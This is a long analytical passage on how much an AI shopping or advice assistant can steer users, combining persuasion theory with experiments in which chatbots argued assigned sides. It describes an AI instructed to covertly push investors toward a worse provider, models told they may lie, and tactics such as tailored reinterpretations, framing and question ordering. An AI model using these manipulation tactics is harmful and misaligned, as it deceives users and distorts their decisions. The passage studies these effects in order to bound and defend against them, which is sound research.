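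Under a likelihood-ratio cap of 1.01, the assistant could still get a nearly indifferent user to buy 99% of the time, because that user's choice jumped at the threshold. The quantal response curve has no jump, and its slope is at most λ/4. The expected gain in our example changes by 2 for each unit of belief, so if a belief moves by d, the chance of buying changes by at most λd/2. With λ = 5 and a cap of 1.01, that change is at most about 0.6 percentage points for every prior. This limit on steering holds for all users with λ no higher than 5 who choose between these two options with these payoffs. If λ can be arbitrarily high, the jump returns and the worst case is 99% again.

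Designers therefore need an upper limit on how sharply people respond, and an average from an experiment wouldn't provide one. Feng and colleagues consider the same uncertainty from the sender's side and look for strategies that work well across a range of rationality levels.

A designer can't assume that users' errors will protect them, even if the errors make them harder to persuade. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) studies a sender and receiver with quadratic payoffs. It finds that the sender shares less information as the receiver departs further from Bayes' rule, which can leave the receiver worse off. The conservative shopper, by contrast, gained because the assistant had to be more honest with them. The paper suggests that the effect may have no consistent direction in general.

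Different users also make different errors. Suppose half of users are Bayesian and half are conservative with equal weights, all with a prior of 0.3. De Clippel and Zhang show how to find the sender's best strategy by averaging the two groups' sales curves and then drawing the envelope. An assistant that can't tell the groups apart does best by satisfying the conservative users, and it sells 42.9% of the time. If it can tell from the conversation which kind each user is, it sells to Bayesian users 60% of the time and to conservative users 42.9% of the time, an average of 51.4%. The limit a designer calculates for the mixed population is therefore too low if the assistant can recognise how each user reasons. It may be even further below the true figure if the assistant can change the error itself by suggesting how the user should read the evidence.

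## Arguments, interpretations and framing: influence without new evidence

Much of what an assistant writes gives the user no new evidence. It may suggest how to interpret a product's test result the user has already seen, work out a consequence of facts the user already has, or list the same products in a different order. An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing about the products from any of these, but each can change what a person buys.

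### A new reading of old data

Suppose the user has already seen the result of the 75% test, and it was unfavourable. The correct probability that the product suits them is now 0.125. The assistant has no other information, but it points out that the test compares products with past purchases, and that people often love things unlike anything they have bought before. The assistant is proposing a different table for the test, without adding any evidence about the product.

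Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. A *reading* of some data gives the probability of that data in each state. Its *fit* is the overall probability it gives to the data, given the user's prior. The user compares their default reading with the one the persuader proposes, adopts the one with the higher fit, and then applies Bayes' rule correctly. If the default is the correct table, its fit for an unfavourable result is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.6.

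Let L(x) be the probability that a reading gives to the data in state x, and F its fit. By Bayes' rule,

posterior(x) = prior(x) × L(x) / F.

Since L(x) is at most 1, the posterior of any state is at most its prior divided by F. A reading that greatly raises the probability of some state must therefore have a low fit. If we define the *movement* of a belief as the largest ratio of posterior to prior in any state, the best possible fit of a reading that produces this belief is 1/movement. To be adopted, the reading must fit at least as well as the default, so the persuader can produce a belief exactly when, for every state,

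posterior(x) ≤ prior(x) / fit of the default reading.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody can convince us that the shot shows he is the next LeBron James, because successful free throws would then have to be about as rare as players like him.

For the shopping user, the limit after an unfavourable result is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough for a purchase. The assistant can reach it with the interpretation that the test fails every suitable product and three-sevenths of unsuitable ones. This interpretation's fit is also 0.6, and in the model, ties go to the persuader. The user already buys after a favourable result, so sales reach 100%. An assistant that could only garble this test for a Bayesian user would sell 46.7% of the time.

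Further bad news can give the assistant more room. With independent errors, the limits are:

| Results the user has seen | Fit of the correct reading | Correct probability | Highest belief the assistant can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 favourable | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1 unfavourable | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 unfavourable | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 3 unfavourable | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1 |

The last row requires the user to accept that three failures in a row prove the product suits them, which few people would. These limits assume that the user will consider every reading, but in another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, the user is more selective. An entrepreneur has had two failures followed by three successes. An investor who thinks the same unknown success rate applies to all five ventures puts the chance of another success at 57%. A persuader then argues that "this time is different"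 and only the last three ventures count. The investor accepts this reading because it makes the record about five times as probable, and their estimate rises to 80%. If the investor were open to every reading, the persuader could raise it to 99%.

This limits influence, but the limit depends on the user's prior and default reading. A patient with no idea how to interpret a medical test has a default with a fit close to zero, and a persuader can lead them to any belief. The assistant's own experiment doesn't appear in the formula, so making its replies less informative doesn't tighten the limit. The earlier bounds rely on the user knowing how the evidence depends on the state and keeping to that knowledge. Without this assumption, a single favourable result from the 75% test can multiply the user's odds by 7, while the likelihood-ratio bound allows a factor of 3.

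A second adviser is only a partial remedy. The adviser can beat the sales assistant by arguing that the test result was bound to happen whether or not the product was suitable. That interpretation has the maximum fit of 1 and leaves the user's belief at 0.3. It prevents the mistaken purchase after an unfavourable result, but it works equally well against a favourable one, and the user then loses the 0.05 that the honest test was worth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between persuaders tends to neutralise data in this way and doesn't reliably lead people to the truth.

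### Several readings prepared in advance

The assistant doesn't even need to know the test result. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, studies a persuader who offers several readings before the user sees the data, each designed for a different outcome. Suppose the assistant suggests two ways to think about the test:

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A: probability if the product suits | 1 | 0 |
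| Reading A: probability if it does not | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Reading B: probability if the product suits | 0 | 1 |
| Reading B: probability if it does not | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Fit of A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fit of B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| User's belief under the better-fitting reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reading A is "a good result is a good sign" and reading B is "the best products are the ones the test predicts you won't like". The user adopts A after a favourable result and B after an unfavourable one, and buys in both cases. A Bayesian's posteriors must average to the prior, but this user's posteriors are both above it.

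Aina's theorem gives the limit. With two outcomes, the fits of any one reading add up to 1. For the user to choose A after a favourable result, A's fit there must be at least 1 minus B's fit for an unfavourable result. The fits of the two readings, each for its own outcome, must therefore add up to at least 1. By the trade-off between fit and movement, the assistant can lead a user with a prior of 0.3 to a higher belief p after one result and q after the other exactly when

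0.3/p + 0.3/q ≥ 1.

The persuader can therefore produce a belief of 0.6 after either result, but not 0.7 after both. The limit loosens as the number of possible outcomes grows. If no state has a prior below 1 divided by that number, the persuader can produce any belief after each outcome, so the limit does not protect a user with a prior of 0.3 when the test has four grades. Adding one imaginary outcome removes the limit for every prior. If the user believes that the test sometimes returns "perfect match", though it never does, each reading can assign its spare probability to that outcome instead of to results that other readings are meant to explain.

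The assistant writes the same two suggestions regardless of the state or the result, so its replies have a min-capacity of zero and a likelihood ratio of 1. Limiting the assistant's knowledge does not restrict these replies, because they use none of it. Unlike plain flattery, this constant message influences the user through evidence that the user gets elsewhere.

The same pair of interpretations can have opposite effects on different people. In Aina's example, a financial adviser tells clients both that early success predicts long-run success and that what goes down goes up. An investor who starts out 70% sure that the market will rise becomes certain that it will, whatever they know about past returns, while one who starts out 30% sure becomes certain that it will fall. An assistant that can gauge a user's prior from the conversation can avoid offering a pair that would have the wrong effect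 on that user.

Aina also shows that the beliefs of users who average the interpretations they hear, or weigh them by Bayes' rule, stay within the same limits. So the inequality covers many kinds of user with a given prior, though a user who asked why the assistant was offering two contradictory interpretations might not change their beliefs at all.

### Conclusions the user could not compute

An ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of what they know, so they learn nothing from being told that 8,051 is 83 times 97, or from a proof based on axioms they already accept. Real users can learn a great deal from both the factorization and the proof.

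Suppose a shoe suits the user if its width matches their feet. Feet and shoe are each equally likely to be wide or narrow, and the user has both measurements. But this user considers the measurements one at a time, as on a list of pros and cons, and neither alone is informative about the fit. The assistant then writes "They match." This message is a garbling of the two measurements because it leaves out the widths, but it is all the user needs to judge the fit.

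*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to measure how much a message helps a reader predict the state, given the prediction methods the reader can carry out. The surprise of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the true state. The message's *usable information* for that reader is the amount by which it reduces the lowest average surprise that any of these methods can achieve. If the reader can carry out every possible method, this equals mutual information.

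The user in the shoe example gets 0 bits of usable information from the two measurements and 1 bit from "They match." If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, its message still provides 0.53 bits. A noisy garbling can therefore have more influence than its source. The easy half of Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its proof assumes that someone with the original message can apply the garbling privately. Here that requires comparing two widths, which this user doesn't do.

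Xu and colleagues note that an encrypted message contains the same mutual information as the decrypted text but is almost useless to a human reader. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but says that the inequality still holds, because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any more. The two statements are compatible because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and does not hold for usable information.

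*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by separating the information a computationally limited observer can get from data into structure and apparent randomness. Assuming standard cryptography is secure, a pseudorandom generator can stretch a short seed into a long string of digits that no efficient method can tell from random ones. A limited observer finds almost no structure in the string, although a short program and the seed reproduce all of it. The paper also shows that the order of data matters to such observers. It is about training models, not advising people, but it suggests why a reader can learn different things from two explanations with identical content.

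The usable information in a text depends on the reader as well as the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) applied this measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. After the release of ChatGPT, new listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about whether an AI shopping agent would select the product, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with people, usable information changed little or not at all. The measure doesn't record the direction of influence. A listing style that made agents more likely to buy could score the same as one that put them off, and a style that made every agent buy everything would score zero, because the decisions would be predictable without reading the listings.

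An assistant can also use its computing power to choose which known facts to mention. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, argues that it is hard to find a set of facts that raises someone's probability for a claim above a threshold, but easy to be persuaded by such a set. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found an error in Wojtowicz's proof and showed that the task is easy when the threshold is certainty, but gave a new proof that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how hard a typical sales pitch is to construct. But it suggests how someone with access to all the relevant facts could still be open to persuasion by an assistant that searches through them faster.

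When an AI offers arguments but no new evidence, a user's payoff still can't exceed what an ideal Bayesian would get from the same information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation of an AI's prediction as a garbling of the prediction and the data behind it. The explanation has no value to an ideal agent who has both, though it may help a person. In an example with hospital data, including chest X-rays, the upper limit is about 0.12 higher than the payoff from treating all patients alike. This limit doesn't restrict how far an AI can steer a user, since a convincing explanation can lead a doctor to follow a wrong prediction.

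Some of the earlier bounds hold again if we treat the conclusion itself as the state. A user with a 60-page insurance contract may be unable to tell whether it covers them, and assign a probability of 0.3 that it does. If such estimates are accurate on average and the user knows how the assistant answers, the limit of prior divided by threshold applies as before. But the ceiling experiment must then include everything the assistant can work out from public material, so a more capable model raises the ceiling even without new facts.

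### Order, defaults and questions

Presentation can affect a decision even when the user understands every word. Doctors can tell patients that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Each statement implies the other, so they are equally informative in Blackwell's order, and any Bayesian would make the same choice after hearing either. Frey and Ethayarajh cite research that patients are far more likely to consent when they hear survival rates. They also cite a study of US retirement plans in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%, although employees had the same options with or without it. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that having the chatbot rank sponsored books higher was enough to shift choices towards them.

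States and payoffs alone can't represent framing effects. A decision problem doesn't specify which action is listed first, which one applies if the user does nothing, or which one is in bold. Two presentations that differ only in these respects describe the same decision problem, so the theory predicts the same choice.

An assistant that asks questions has even more control, because it decides which options the user compares. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model each question as dividing the available items into groups. The user can sense each group's average value but not the values of the individual items within it. The user chooses the group with the highest average, the assistant divides that group, and the process repeats until one item remains.

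Suppose four products are worth 10, 5, 1 and 0 to the user. If the assistant asks "Would you like the first one, or something else?", the user compares 10 with an average of 2 for the other three and gets the best product. If it asks the same question about the second product, the user compares 5 with an average of about 3.7 and takes the second. Both questions are honest and the user answers both sensibly, but the second question leaves them with a product worth half as much.

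Banchio and colleagues prove that the user ends up with an item worth at least the average of all items. Each time the assistant splits a group, at least one part has an average no lower than the whole group's, and the user picks the part with the highest average. In the example the average is 4, so no series of questions can lead the user to the third or fourth product. If values are never negative, then with n items the user gets at least 1/(n − 1) of the best item's value, or a quarter with five products. The guarantee of at least the average holds for any values and any objective the assistant has, but it relies on the user judging averages correctly.

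The earlier bounds apply to decision problems that are fixed before the assistant writes anything. In this model, the assistant builds the choices as it goes, and the user doesn't look ahead to the next question. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio gives the example of asking an assistant to recommend a restaurant. By the time it asks whether the user prefers meat or fish, it has already made the most important choice, which is what to ask and in what order.

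### Could a larger state space include the presentation?

A defender of the signal model might reply that we have left something out of the state. If employees take automatic enrolment as a sign that their employer recommends the pension, we can add whether the employer recommends it to the state, and the default then has a likelihood ratio like any other message. Similarly, if opting out takes effort, we can subtract that effort from the payoff.

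This explains some of the effect, and an experiment could measure how much. Experimenters could tell people that a coin toss determined the default or the order of the list, while keeping the effort of switching the same. A Bayesian would then no longer treat the default or the order as evidence, so any influence that remained beyond what the effort explains would not come from evidence.

To represent the rest, we would have to make the presentation itself part of the state. "Suitable and listed first" and "suitable and listed fifth" would be different states, with different payoffs from buying. We could then explain any pattern of choices by assigning a payoff of 1 to whatever the user chose under each presentation and 0 to everything else. Because the model could fit every pattern, it would predict nothing. No choice would count as a mistake either, since the user would always get the option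 with the highest payoff.

The bounds also fail after the change. The user can see which product is first, so the list reveals that part of the state with certainty, and its likelihood ratio is unlimited. The limit of prior divided by threshold fails because it relies on the assistant being unable to change how often each state occurs, but an assistant that controls the order can put the sponsored product first every time.

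Comparing the assistant with a trusted reference policy avoids this problem, because that bound covers any difference in the text, including wording, order and questions. Every list has an order, but the reference can list five products in random order. An assistant that always puts the sponsored product first and shuffles the rest is at a total variation distance of 0.8 from this reference. No list is more than five times as likely under the assistant, so if 10% of users buy the sponsored product from the reference's list, at most 50% can buy it from the assistant's. To stay within a distance of 0.05, the assistant could put the sponsored product first at most 25% of the time, compared with 20% for the reference.

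## What experiments with people and AI systems show

If a Bayesian user knows how an assistant chooses its answers, their beliefs after seeing those answers average to their prior. Experimenters can check for this by randomly assigning which side an AI argues for on each of many questions. People who know how the AI chooses its answers and update correctly will move towards its side on some questions and away from it on others, and the movements will cancel out. If people move towards the assigned side on average, they have either misjudged how the AI chooses its answers or departed from Bayes' rule.

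In several recent experiments, people moved towards the AI's side, often by a lot, but it is harder to tell which of the two mistakes they made.

### A choice with a right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave online participants an investment choice in which one option was always better. Each participant received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided once how much to put into an index fund every period. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

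The final value of the fund is (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × a factor that depends only on the market. The market factor is the same for both providers, so it doesn't affect which one is better. Provider A is better if x is 66 or less, and Provider B is better if x is 67 or more.

The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had access to x and all the fees, which the participants could also see. A random draw determined which provider it promoted to each participant. Its instructions were to steer the user subtly and never mention that it was committed to a provider.

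The final sample of 3,700 people included 300 investors without advice and 600 in each of three groups: one with a neutrally presented chatbot, one with a chatbot presented as their bank's, and one with another participant who earned a commission for a successful recommendation. A smaller group of 200 received advice from people who said they worked as financial advisers. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better provider:

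| Source of advice | Adviser promotes the better provider | Adviser promotes the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Both chatbots steered people further than the lay advisers did. The professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbots, and did not differ significantly from them when promoting the worse provider.

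Without advice, an investor picks the randomly promoted provider half the time on average. With the neutral chatbot, this rises to about 76%, a steering effect of 26 percentage points. Across both versions of that chatbot, 61% of investors chose the better provider, about the same as without advice.

Capping the informativeness of the recommendation would not have prevented this. The chatbot was equally likely to recommend either provider whichever one was better, so the recommendation by itself had a likelihood ratio of 1 and a min-capacity of zero. (The arguments around it may have carried some information, since the better provider is easier to defend.)

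### Did the investors trust the chatbot rationally?

An ideal Bayesian would have worked out the answer from the fees and ignored the advice. For someone who can't do that calculation, following a competent adviser is sensible. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time. Users of the neutral chatbot did not know it had other instructions.

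Even a fairly suspicious user can be rational to follow the chatbot. Suppose a user is 64% sure of their own choice, and thinks the chatbot gives an honest and correct answer with probability h and otherwise promotes either provider at random. If the chatbot recommends the other provider, the likelihood ratio in that provider's favour is (1 + h)/(1 − h). This outweighs the user's odds of 64 to 36 when h exceeds 0.28, so the user should then switch.

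The explanation fits less well for people who invested 67 units or more. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose the better provider, but fewer than half did when either chatbot promoted the worse one. If their confidence matched their accuracy, h would have to be at least 0.75 for switching to be rational. But they may have been right without being confident. Greubel and colleagues suggest that participants may have picked the provider with the lower management fee, which gives the right answer for everyone in this group.

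The experiment with the bank's chatbot tests trust more directly, because investors knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. The researchers expected this to weaken the chatbot's influence but found no significant difference. This is evidence against the rational explanation but does not rule it out. Investors did not know which choice would trigger the bonus, and a user whose h fell from 0.9 to 0.4 would still have followed the advice. The comparison was also too imprecise to exclude a reduction of a few points in the chatbot's influence.

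People do discount some sources. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. People may find a political bias easier to allow for than the bank's interest, because they have some idea which way the bias points.

The investors had little at stake. Someone who invested all 100 units could expect to lose only about 6 pence by choosing the wrong provider, and nobody could expect to lose more than 9 pence. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a chatbot can talk people into the large losses that the likelihood-ratio bound limits for a Bayesian. Real fund fees recur for decades, though, so the same mistake with a pension could be expensive.

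### Belief change during a conversation

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 255 conversations in which GPT-5 argued against a participant's initial view. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation and after each of the AI's messages. Some conversations were about general claims, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and others about decisions in the participant's own life.

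People moved significantly further towards the AI's position than a control group that talked about something unrelated, but the control group had only nine people. A good control group matters here because the AI always argued against each person's initial view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again.

In one set of 84 conversations with GPT-5, 44 people's agreement moved by an average of 4 points, while the other 40 people's moved by an average of 44. The second group moved most at the start and then moved partway back. If we treat agreement as a probability, a Bayesian can move by 44 points only if the whole conversation is at least 6.5 times as likely in one state as in the other. GPT-5 was told to argue for its assigned side whatever the truth and was allowed to lie, so most of what it wrote would probably have been much the same in either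 state.

The drift back is also hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule, under which nobody should be able to predict that a belief will fall. Some of the drift may be an artefact of sorting people by how far their beliefs moved, which tends to pick out temporary swings.

The researchers also built a simulated user with a small network of related beliefs. For the claim about social media, one such belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into points, identifies the beliefs each point concerns, and rates the point's relevance, force and direction (for or against the belief). A program then updates the odds of those beliefs and calculates what this implies for the main claim. For example, a point with a force of 0.5 and a direction of 0.8 multiplies a belief's odds by 1 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 1.4.

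This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio based on how convincing a point looks, instead of how much likelier this persuader is to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The model therefore describes someone who reasons consistently from mistaken likelihoods, so an AI that can write forceful points for either side can lead this person to either conclusion.

Moore and colleagues' network model simulates a user who converses like a person, but they have not yet shown that it predicts beliefs much better than an ordinary language model does. A language model acting as judge scored the network model's conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real participants and 64.7 for an ordinary language model playing a person. When the researchers started each simulation from a real participant's beliefs and compared the results with what people later reported,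 the average error was 0.143 for the network model and 0.145 for the ordinary one. The human data for this comparison came from a single statement, and the researchers treat the result as a pilot.

### Political persuasion and the number of claims

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political statements. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised agreement by 11.8 percentage points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Giving the models personal information about the user added less than half a percentage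 point on average.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that advocated one of the top two candidates in an election, and measured how their candidate preferences changed. The experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election, with more than 2,000 participants, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. AIs on both sides shifted preferences, mostly among people who initially opposed the AI's candidate. Roughly a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues measured persisted more than a month later.

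The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). They could still have misjudged how much evidence it could find. Suppose people expect an advocate to have three good arguments for a weak case and ten for a strong one. If they apply Bayes' rule with those expectations, an AI that can produce ten arguments for any case will convince them every time, until they learn that ten arguments from an AI are very weak evidence of a strong case.

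That could explain why people moved towards the AI's side on average across hundreds of political statements, but the experiments can't separate this mistake from overreaction to evidence. Agreement with a policy also depends partly on values, so it isn't a probability, and an argument can change how someone weighs a consideration without telling them any new fact.

The number of factual claims seems to matter a great deal for persuasion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of about 467,000 claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when they had to supply more facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell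 from 78% to 62%.

The falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing so many claims than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. In the Nature experiments, too, the evidence the AIs gave for their candidates was not always factual, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both sets of experiments.

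Newer models out-persuade people by a wider margin than earlier models did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations in which people talked with human persuaders or with AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The AI models raised agreement by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers.

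Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims, as the share of claims that were false correlated only weakly (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Requiring every claim to be true would therefore probably leave much of the influence in place, as long as an AI can find enough true claims for either side.

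In one experiment, researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Its average reply fell from 294 words to 55, each arriving after about a minute and a half, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This reduced the effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, and brought the AI level with debaters who had received extra coaching. A 55-word reply can still carry about 1,000 bits, so the earlier bound on message length gives no useful limit here. No known theorem establishes how much shorter, slower replies must reduce influence.

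The 2025 experiments allow a similar comparison for best-of-n sampling. At each turn the researchers drew 12 or 20 replies and sent the one that a trained model rated most persuasive. Under the density-ratio cap for the best of 20, a decision that people already make 40% of the time could become certain. In the experiment, choosing among 20 replies from leading models added only 0.8 points of agreement, and choosing among 12 from open Llama models added 2.3. The worst case is evidently far from typical, but the rating model may also have been poor at predicting what persuades people, in which case a better one could gain more agreement from the same 20 replies.

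When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. But a decision can have lasting consequences even if the influence behind it fades. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, but the charity had kept the original donations.

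### Comparing people with an ideal Bayesian

Researchers including Jessica Hullman, Jason Hartline and Ziyang Guo measure how well people use information by comparing them with a Bayesian decision-maker in the same experiment. They write down the payoffs and how often each combination of state and signal occurs. The *rational baseline* is the best expected payoff from the prior alone. The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff from choosing the best action after each signal. The shopping user has a prior of 0.3 and earns 1 for a correct choice, so the baseline is 0.70. With the 75% test, the benchmark is 0.75.

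*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* considers people who must choose between their own answer and an AI's. Someone who always picks the same source can do no better than the more accurate of the two. The benchmark is the payoff from making the best choice between them in each case, given everything the person can see. No participant can beat this benchmark on average.

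Interpreting a score requires knowing the baseline. In an example from *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization (2023)*, people make decisions using charts. The baseline is 1.57 million simulated dollars and the benchmark is 1.77 million. Someone who never looked at the charts could therefore earn 89% of the ideal payoff, so a participant who earned 90% would have gained almost nothing from them.

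We can do the same calculation for the fund experiment, counting correct choices. The investors could see everything they needed, so the benchmark is 100%. Provider B was better for about 60% of those without advice, so always choosing B gives a baseline of about 60%. The unadvised investors were right 64% of the time, only a tenth of the way from the baseline to the benchmark. Investors whose chatbot promoted the worse provider were right about 35% of the time, much less often than if they had always picked Provider B.

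A more accurate AI may not help if it only repeats what people already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* therefore distinguishes the value of an AI's signal alone from its value when combined with the human's information.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making (2025)* measures what a signal could add to the decisions people already make. It treats those decisions as a signal and calculates how much more an ideal Bayesian could earn by seeing both signals than by seeing the decisions alone. Suppose the shopping user sees the 75% test but buys after only half of its favourable results. A Bayesian could earn 0.725 by seeing only these decisions and 0.75 by also seeing the test results. The user has therefore left 0.025 unused, which is half of the test's value. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration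 (2024)* uses the same idea to look for information that people overlook.

These methods measure the user's payoff, so they can miss steering. They would not detect it in the sale-maximising rule, because a user with a prior of 0.3 who follows every recommendation earns exactly the benchmark payoff.

### Unusual users and untried messages

An average rise of 14 points could mean everybody moved by 14 points, or one person in seven moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. The conversations that Moore and colleagues recorded suggest people vary a lot. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, but each subgroup result is also an average.

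Rare reactions are easy to miss. If none of 600 participants reacts in some extreme way, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% at the 95% confidence level, or 5,000 people in every million users. This bound assumes that the users resemble the participants. The participants in these studies were mostly paid volunteers who talked with an AI for a few minutes, so we can learn little from them about someone who confides in the same assistant every day.

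Each participant also experiences only one condition, so nobody observes what the same person would have done in another. In the fund experiment, 63.7% of people chose the better provider without advice, and 34.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one, so the chatbot must have changed the choices of at least 29% of people. The true figure could be as high as 98% if the chatbot put most people off the better provider while prompting others to work out the fees and choose it. That is far-fetched but consistent with the two percentages.

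The search over messages is even less complete. The researchers tested what particular models wrote under particular instructions, and other instructions or training can produce more persuasive text. From their 2025 data, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and would move those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments.

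Experiments can therefore provide a lower limit on the worst case, but not an upper one. In the fund experiment, the two versions of the neutral chatbot led to choices that differed by 53 percentage points, so the average investor's Dobrushin coefficient, the largest difference that any two messages could make to their choice, is at least 0.53. An upper limit below 1 would require knowing how people react to messages that nobody has shown them.

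Simulated users can read far more texts than human participants, but a search for dangerous messages may exploit faults in the simulation. Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. On average, it moved ordinary language models playing people further than GPT-5's arguments did. Compared with five leading models, it ranked first or second with the ordinary simulated users and last with the network model. A developer who searched with the wrong simulator could guard against repetition but miss the arguments that work on people.

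## Limiting how decisions use the assistant's advice

No experiment can find the most persuasive text an assistant might write. But a designer who can't limit the assistant's messages may still control how they affect actions, for example by fixing in advance how far a recommendation can move a decision or how many people will get a treatment.

### Trusting advice only within a range

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study a user who knows how well informed an adviser is, but not whether it is honest. With a known probability h, the adviser truthfully reports its probabilities for the states. Otherwise it can report anything. The user looks for the decision rule with the best guarantee, which is h times the payoff from honest reports plus (1 − h) times the payoff from the most damaging ones.

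They prove that every optimal rule amounts to choosing a *trust region*, a set of beliefs. If the adviser's report falls inside the region, the user takes it at face value and combines it with their own information by Bayes' rule. If it falls outside, the user acts as if the adviser had reported whichever belief on the region's edge leads to the best decision if the original report is true.

In the proof, a dishonest adviser can send any message, so the damage it can do depends only on the set of responses the user might make, not on which message triggers which response. Once the user has chosen that set, they lose nothing by answering each message with the response in it that would be best if the message were honest.

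With two states the region is an interval. In the paper's medical example, an AI reads an X-ray and a doctor decides whether to order more tests. A correct decision pays 1 and a mistake pays 0. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and an honest AI's probability of sickness is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The same is true of the doctor's own, independent assessment. For h above 1/2, the lower edge of the interval is

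[√((1 − h)(1 + 2h)) − (1 − h)] / 2h,

and the upper edge is 1 minus this.

| Probability that the AI is honest | Reports taken at face value | Largest factor by which a report can change the doctor's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 11 |

If h is 0.9 and the AI reports a 99% chance of sickness, the doctor treats it as 76%. In the worst case, a dishonest AI gives high reports for patients it thinks are probably healthy and low reports for those it thinks are probably sick. Reports above 76% then come from both honest and dishonest AIs, and 76% of the patients with such reports are sick.

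In the last column, the doctor rather than the AI enforces a likelihood-ratio bound. When h is 0.9, no AI report can lead to tests for a patient whom the doctor alone would consider less than 24% likely to be sick.

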